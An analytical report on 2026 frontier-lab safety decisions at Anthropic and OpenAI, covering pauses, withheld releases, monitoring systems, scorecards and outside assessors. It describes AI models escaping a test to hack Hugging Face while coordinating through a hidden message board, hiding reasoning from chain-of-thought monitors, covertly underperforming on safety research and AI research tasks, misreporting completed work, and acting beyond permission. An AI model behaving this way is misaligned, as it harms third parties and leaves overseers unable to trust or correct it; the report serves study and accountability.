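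The public got a model that refused much of the dangerous work, so the release didn't prove that the earlier warning was empty, as Marcus believed. But on 22 May Anthropic had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such a model, and it released one 18 days later. The safeguards may have been nearly ready in May, or the company may have lowered its standard. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because there was no published test for what counted as strong enough.

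The safeguards also affected harmless work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed over about 8% of the tasks in its general test, mostly science questions. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, was not public, so outside testers could not evaluate it independently and Khlaaf's complaint about access still applied to it.

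### Hidden limits on AI research

Users soon found another restriction. When Fable 5's safeguards detected certain kinds of AI research, such as training a competing language model, the model could refuse or give deliberately worse answers without telling the user. Anthropic had described the practice in a system card of more than 300 pages.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, called this "shockingly hostile" in a post quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had apologised and changed the policy by 10 June, the day after the release. The company kept the restriction but agreed to tell users when it applied.

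Secretly reducing the quality of a model's answers does more harm than refusing to answer, because a researcher may trust a bad answer, publish it or wrongly conclude that the model is weak. A company can reasonably refuse to help competitors copy its model, and it may have safety reasons for limiting work on very capable AI. Secrecy can make a filter harder to evade, but Anthropic already told users when it blocked help with biology and hacking, which are more obvious misuse risks, so it is hard to see why AI research needed a secret method.

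The dispute also shows that public release helps accountability. Thousands of people could notice and complain about Fable 5's behaviour within a day, whereas only a few partners could have noticed a similar problem in Mythos 5.

### The November statement and the training delay

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI systems while racing to build one first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to stop promising to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Both safety campaigners and people who want faster AI development signed. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures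 by 24 November.

Anthropic could have handled Mythos Preview well and still face the charge of racing, because a company can be careful about who uses a model while speeding up the development of more dangerous ones. Anthropic replies that others would build them anyway and that it is better to have a cautious company among the leaders, but that argument also favours its own business.

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It would also release no new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, up from 24 hours in February.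 Amodei said that no incident had prompted these measures.

Anthropic's policy did not require this delay either, and the company had argued in February that slowing down alone could make the world less safe. The announcement suggests it now sees some value in a short unilateral pause, or expects others to follow. Halting new releases could cost it sales, so the halt is better evidence of good faith than another statement of principles. The effect may still be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of two to three days, partly because it is short compared with the full course of AI development. Outsiders can't easily tell when Anthropic starts training a model, though they will see when it next releases one.

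## OpenAI's pauses and withheld release of Astra models, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other online services. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused some of its training, released GPT-6 Astra with limits on its hacking abilities, and cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1.

Outsiders can compare what OpenAI did with what it had promised because its policy covered hacking, whereas Anthropic's did not when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

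### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2023, was in force that summer. It covers only severe harm, meaning events that kill or badly injure thousands of people, or that cause economic damage of at least several hundred billion dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research.

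Each has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it would make existing kinds of attack much easier or more common, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of the following without human help:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems
- invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal

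OpenAI must have safeguards against severe harm before it releases a model rated High. For one rated Critical, it also needs them during development, because someone could steal the model, or the model could cause damage by itself, before its release.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since an attacker would try to get around refusals. It can follow these with slower work by experts. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint for a year at a time. The group makes recommendations but can't stop a release. The chief executive or a deputy decides, and can do so without consulting the group. A committee of the board can review the decision. The board can reverse it, and no one else can overrule the chief executive.

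The 2023 version of the policy also assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to run tests and report every month. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The 2025 version does not mention the team, so disbanding it would not have broken the policy.

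### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Fortune (2026) reports that it involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. As part of the test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

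On 5 August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents (models that use software tools on their own) had worked together for months before the attack, leaving notes for one another on a message board that employees did not know about. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Forlini (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that closely tracking agents' records was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its highest-risk work closely.

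This was an accident, since nobody was trying to misuse the models. But the abilities involved were ones a criminal would want, and the victims were real companies.

Other labs had similar problems. Anthropic found that its models had breached real systems during tests, and Meta reported that a model had escaped its test environment in a similar way. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its hacking tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

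### The August pause

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the break-in, was Critical. It said it had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and said that government agencies and safety organisations would test the model.

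Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. OpenAI acted first on Astra, and a White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests that no leading lab had previously committed to slowing work on its own model because of hacking risks. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public but had not stopped developing it.

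OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run and a significant amount of other work on Astra were still on hold.

It also described a new monitoring system. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, a small chunk of text the model produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of an important security boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false,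 they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, a large expense, though not 20% of the company's total computing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

### What the framework required

OpenAI's rules for Critical models changed between 2023 and 2025:

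| | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) | 2025 version | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to High or below, apart from work that improves safety | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security rules, but continued some that did |
| Release | Release only if safeguards reduce the risk to medium or below | Release only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Released Astra with restrictions two days after rating it Critical |
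| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outsiders test the model if OpenAI thinks this is warranted and feasible | Said government agencies and safety organisations would test Astra |

The 2025 version was stricter in one way. A model could be rated Critical for finding flaws if it could exploit them in "many" well-defended systems, whereas the 2023 version required it to be able to exploit them in all software. Astra might not have met the 2023 definition.

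OpenAI probably kept to the wording of the 2025 version. A literal halt would have stopped all development of Astra until the safeguards were worked out, but on 7 August OpenAI only suspected that the model was Critical. It had introduced stricter controls by the time it confirmed this on 1 September. Acting on a suspicion was also more cautious than waiting for proof.

It is harder to tell whether those controls were good enough. The 2025 framework gives detailed examples of safeguards for High models but not for Critical ones, and OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it released Astra 16 days later. It mentioned no new version when it announced the Critical rating or the release. OpenAI therefore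 had to decide which safeguards a Critical model needed while it was preparing to sell Astra.

The phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't help much either. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objects that the phrase could describe the right safeguards for a model at any level of danger. The 2023 rule was easier to check, because OpenAI would have rerun its tests with the model's safeguards on and reported a lower score. OpenAI dropped this method in 2025 as flawed and promised to assess each safeguard separately. That may well measure the risk better, but it leaves more to the company's judgement.

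OpenAI's posts about the pause and the release also don't mention what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the board's committee reviewed the decisions. Outsiders can read the rules on who should decide but can't tell how much the advisers influenced the decisions.

### Whether the pause came too late

OpenAI can be criticized for pausing only after its models had attacked other companies. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" but part of a wider effort to keep up with more capable models.

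OpenAI's own account suggests that the break-in mattered more than this implies. The company wrote that immediately afterward it stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers. In September it said that the two-week training pause had also followed the break-in. It did not give exact dates in these posts, but before it concluded that Astra might be Critical, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told the security conference that OpenAI was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". So the break-in probably started the slowdown, and the framework then extended it.

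The framework would not have triggered a pause for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had rated the model High, below the level at which it had promised to halt development. This is a serious weakness in the threshold, since the model had already helped to break into five organisations' systems. OpenAI had warned in the 2025 framework that a High model might get past its sandboxes and monitoring, and had required safeguards against this for large-scale internal use. But it admitted that it had not been monitoring all the training and other work in which models used tools.

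Once OpenAI knew about the problem, it delayed its most important research and rebuilt much of its testing system while preparing for an expected sale of shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, also preparing to sell shares, had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue without slowing down. The pause is fairly good evidence that OpenAI would accept significant disruption to fix a known danger, but much weaker evidence that it would look for the danger in time.

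As of 18 August, OpenAI had still not published a full explanation of the break-in, which would have helped outsiders judge whether the new measures were adequate. Forlini noted that the public did not know what OpenAI had asked its agents to do, or whether it had known at the time that they were attacking other companies. OpenAI promised a technical report in the coming weeks.

OpenAI tightened its rules further that autumn. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, described safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trained models without an internet connection and would automatically stop a job if a model got online, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). For research work, it could also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. Someone or something still has to notice the problem and give that instruction, so this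 doesn't replace the two half-hour limits from August.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, during which it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it attack a well-defended browser, and it produced an exploit that could run commands on a person's computer when they opened a file.

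OpenAI said it was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers. The maintainers can check whether the flaws are real, so this part of the case for restricting Astra doesn't depend entirely on OpenAI's word.

OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Businesses got it first so they could fix weaknesses in their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. It acknowledged that its filters would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to security.

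OpenAI's restrictions fit the danger it described, as Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview had. The main difference is that Anthropic waited two months before giving the public a model of that class, while OpenAI released a restricted version almost at once. That gave defenders less of a head start and made OpenAI more dependent on its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other filters to catch some of the remaining 8.5%.

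OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face attack. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

In *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. It could deliberately do badly in a test without detection when OpenAI told it to, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

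This matters because the monitoring system OpenAI had introduced a month earlier relied heavily on reading models' reasoning. It also makes the good results harder to interpret, since a model that can hide its reasoning may show fewer signs of misbehavior. OpenAI pointed out that it had seen the model evade monitoring mainly when told to do so. It still disclosed the weakness in a short summary that customers were likely to read.

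### The decision not to release GPT-6.1

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the launch. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it was less truthful with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) calls the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

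The company confirmed the decision the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for customers. Cancelling a launch does not by itself keep staff from using a model, so the tests before internal use that OpenAI had introduced for Astra also matter.

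Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects responses from outside experts, who mostly approved but wanted to know more. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at the University of Oxford, called it "great news" that a company would stop a release after poor safety tests. But he said people needed a way to find out how OpenAI made the decision, and that such choices should not depend only on a voluntary process. He also noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by a model staying within its authorised scope.

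Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, thought it strange that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with unreliable brakes. He added that the published information did not show how likely GPT-6.1 was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step. He argued that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see", and wanted governments to set enforceable rules.

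Baronchelli's comparison also suggests a commercial reason for the decision. An assistant that acts without permission and then misreports what it did could delete a customer's files or spend their money, so GPT-6.1 may have been a bad product. Another public accident soon after Hugging Face would also have been very damaging.

Even so, OpenAI gave up a more capable model that was almost ready to sell, and Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public that October. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 with a warning in a long system card, few customers would have been surprised, because earlier models also sometimes misreported their work. The cancellation is therefore better evidence of good faith than the delay to GPT-2, which came when OpenAI had nothing on sale. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published the test scores, the passing score, and when it had set that standard.

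### GPT-6.2 and the fears of staff

By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Barez had warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared might not fix the underlying cause. The best evidence that OpenAI had fixed the cause would come from outsiders checking GPT-6.2 for dishonest reports and unauthorised actions in situations OpenAI had not trained it for.

The security start-up Gray Swan has published something close to this. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December, GPT-6.2 cheated on tasks in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. GPT-6.2's low rate is encouraging, but cheating on a task is not quite the same as carrying one out without permission, and a model might behave differently over several days of real work.

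In August, Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern internally" because researchers had found the problem to be more widespread and longer-lasting than they first thought. In November, Axios reported staff fears about unreleased models. Such reports deserve some weight, since staff see models that nobody outside the labs can test and have little to gain from worrying people about their employer's products. But to know what a model did and how often, outsiders would need the test results or access for an independent tester.

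### Poor work on safety research

On 4 November OpenAI disclosed in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its staff had noticed a problem when using GPT-6 Astra, the model it had called its most aligned, for safety research. The model sometimes dropped working solutions or made up obstacles, and did not tell staff that it was doing worse work.

To measure this, OpenAI gave the model similar programming tasks and changed the stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. Because the tasks were matched, the gap is unlikely to be due to safety research being harder.

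The poor work was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks. Some safety research looks harmful out of context, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring in order to build a better monitor. OpenAI conceded that the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly. Secretly doing the work badly is worse than refusing openly, and the same was true of Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research. However, Anthropic designed those limits, whereas nobody at OpenAI intended the model to behave this way.

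The disclosure was a good test of OpenAI's candour because it damaged several of the company's earlier claims. In September OpenAI had said that Astra showed evasion largely when researchers asked for it. Here the model hid poor work without being asked, and OpenAI admitted that its monitors had mostly missed it. The finding also undermined part of OpenAI's plan for the future, which depends on models doing security work honestly. In August the company had written that it expected models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

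OpenAI published the numbers, the comparison with the older model and the failure of its monitors, none of which made its product look better. An outsider would have struggled to find the problem, since few people give the model matched research tasks and compare the results. In 2020 Google's lawyers had asked researchers to replace "dangers" with "risks", whereas OpenAI described a failure in a model it was selling. OpenAI may have expected some credit for its honesty, and the outside assessors it was about to let work inside the company might have found the problem themselves. Even so, the disclosure is among the best evidence of candour in any of these cases.

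OpenAI found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning but could not identify the exact cause, which left the most important question open. Without knowing the cause, it is hard to tell whether the same thing happens in other work that a model might object to, or whether a later model has stopped doing it or only become better at hiding it. Admitting this was more useful than offering a confident explanation that might have been wrong, but without an explanation OpenAI can't promise that it has fixed the behaviour.

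### The proposal for shared limits

Shortly before OpenAI published its 18 August account of the pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters at a briefing that labs and countries needed tools for coordinating how fast they developed AI. On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its own training delay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on a series of limits on how far AI may surpass human ability. Under the proposal, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

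Pachocki suggested using perplexity to set the limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). One advantage is that a lab can calculate perplexity early and with little compute, before it knows what the model can do.

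On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures for this measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also said that limits based on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or programming without making it much better at predicting text. That would be unfortunate, because OpenAI had just found that Astra's hidden poor work on safety research increased during that kind of training.

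A shared limit would address Anthropic's February objection that a lab that slows down alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. It would also suit OpenAI, which had paused in August while its main competitor carried on. As with the Preparedness Framework, much would depend on who judged the safeguards and whether they could reject them.

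## What outsiders can check: scorecards, assessors and legal duties

Most of what the public knows about the Astra models comes from OpenAI. Outsiders can check a lab's account against scorecards that compare companies, reports by assessors the lab has given access, and documents the law requires it to publish.

### The two main scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and the harm their products already do. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, benchmark results and a questionnaire. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered the questionnaire. Seven independent experts graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't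 tell how far the experts disagreed.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower. It measures how much a company discloses about how it builds its main model, how the model works and how people use it. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes the first edition, in which researchers checked ten companies on 100 points. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers 13 companies.

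| Company | Safety Index, December 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency Index, 2023 | Transparency Index, 2024 | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | C | C | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Microsoft | Not graded | Not graded | Not scored | 62 | Not scored |

The safety grades have risen since 2024. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes press coverage of the first edition, in which Anthropic got a C, Meta failed and the other four companies got D+ or lower. More recent changes are small. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+. In July all four labs did worst on "existential safety", which includes their plans for controlling very advanced AI, and none got more than a D+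 in that category.

The average transparency score fell by 17 points in 2025, to 41. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the researchers had changed the indicators and made several stricter, which accounts for part of the fall. These changes can't explain why some companies' scores fell much further than others'. Among the six companies included in every edition, Meta dropped from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI dropped from second to second-to-last. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 late.

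### Documents and conduct

The Transparency Index is designed to measure disclosure, so a company could score well by accurately describing a reckless release. IBM scored 95 in 2025, more than twice Anthropic's score, but this doesn't show that IBM is twice as careful. The method may also favour companies that take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted their own reports for scoring, while the index team had to compile Anthropic's.

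The Safety Index covers more of what companies do. Four of its indicators are benchmarks that test the models directly, and others deal with safety incidents, military work and the treatment of whistleblowers. But much of the evidence still comes from the companies. The index also reflects the institute's own agenda. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

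The institute, for example, credited Meta with improving its safety framework by adding detail, but in the same revision Meta had removed its explicit promise to stop development at the critical level. The reviewers did find that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

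A scorecard can also miss conduct that a company has not yet disclosed. In July the institute listed Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, among the industry's constructive efforts. In August Anthropic disclosed a large gap in its use of such filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months, until April 2026. Outsiders could not have discovered the gap by reading Anthropic's safety policies.

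OpenAI tied for the best grade in risk assessment, weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. But the reviewers had found a relevant weakness, and advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before staff used it widely, instead of afterwards. They also advised it to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. They complained that it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Such advice is probably more useful than the grades, because a reader can check later whether the company followed it.

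### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An assessor with access to confidential material can look for problems that a scorecard would miss. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has done more of this than any other group in these cases, and its work on Anthropic shows how much such assessments depend on access.

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR could use the model only through Anthropic's online service and received a small amount of extra information. METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it did so well that the tests could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic to answer more confidently.

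Anthropic published its next company-wide assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August. It argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm. It thought severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely. If a model did misbehave inside the company, Anthropic expected its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most catastrophes. It rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February.

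METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October and was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This is weaker reassurance than Anthropic's own, because it will stop holding as the models become more capable.

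They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. Some examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable an impression, even if every sentence in it was accurate.

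Anthropic could have vetoed this review or cut parts of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. That counts in Anthropic's favour, but readers learned about the criticism only because Anthropic allowed METR to publish it.

METR had reached a similar verdict on the previous report. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too crude, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field since its release.

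Both reviews separate a lab's conclusion from the evidence it offers. A lab can be right about a risk even if its report doesn't adequately support that conclusion, and it may not be right the next time. A headline such as "METR agrees that the risk is low" leaves out the more useful finding, which is how well the lab's evidence supports its conclusion.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

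On 15 October, five days before the misalignment review came out, Anthropic announced much broader access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now work in its offices on company equipment, with access comparable to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto what they publish. However, it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

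The first results under the new terms appeared within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. Withholding it would protect Anthropic's commercial position, and would also serve safety if faster development is dangerous, so an outsider can't separate the two reasons.

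The terms did give METR the useful right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers of Carlini's paper at Google in 2020 had no such warning about removed material.

Inside access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. Anthropic said in its public report that the speedup was considerable but had not yet doubled the pace. Its central estimate in the private version was just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

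The public sentence was true, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to an important number in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which treats AI that can compress two years of progress into one as a special case. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as its assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

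OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. Like Anthropic, OpenAI can remove confidential information. It can also ask an assessor to delay publication, which could matter a great deal if the finding concerns a model about to go on sale.

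Using four groups makes OpenAI less dependent on one assessor's judgement, and a group that specialises in a subject may notice more. But an assessor with a fixed scope is less likely than one with employee-like access to find a problem nobody thought to investigate, such as the filters that weren't running at Anthropic. Both companies also chose their assessors. METR works with both, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about each of them.

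Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, raises a more basic problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing". A financial auditor checks accounts against agreed rules, but nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report tests of good behaviour, but training may simply have taught the models to pass them. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't work out better methods or see where the assessors went wrong.

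Cotra is right about the long run, since a field can't develop standards from verdicts alone. But publishing some evidence would help attackers, and letting an assessor see it is better than letting no outsider see it. METR's reviews also went beyond verdicts by identifying specific faults, such as the missing survey answer, that Anthropic could correct without publishing anything secret.

### Access at Google, Meta and Microsoft

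Google and Meta have allowed a more limited kind of inspection. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which the two companies took part, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. The pilot examined the risk that AI agents working inside a lab might act against it. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the participating companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review private evidence. They could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. METR said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

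This exercise lasted a month, and no assessors were permanently based in the companies. In July the Future of Life Institute was still urging Google DeepMind to set up an independent audit and Meta to find a way to audit its framework. Google has also published outside test results for particular models, including Gemini 4 Argon, but outsiders can learn little about how the company makes decisions from a test of one model.

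Microsoft did not take part in METR's pilot. It is also missing from the current editions of both scorecards, which makes it the hardest of these labs to compare with the others. Outsiders could check its protein study because of how the researchers ran that project, but the rest of its research may not be open to the same checks.

### What the laws require

Labs can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, but laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models to disclose some information.

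California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply directly to large developers. In Europe, the AI Act is the binding law, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply with it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, but Meta declined in July 2025 and must show in some other way that it complies.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
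|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| What labs must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time of its release | A safety framework | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where needed to manage the risk |
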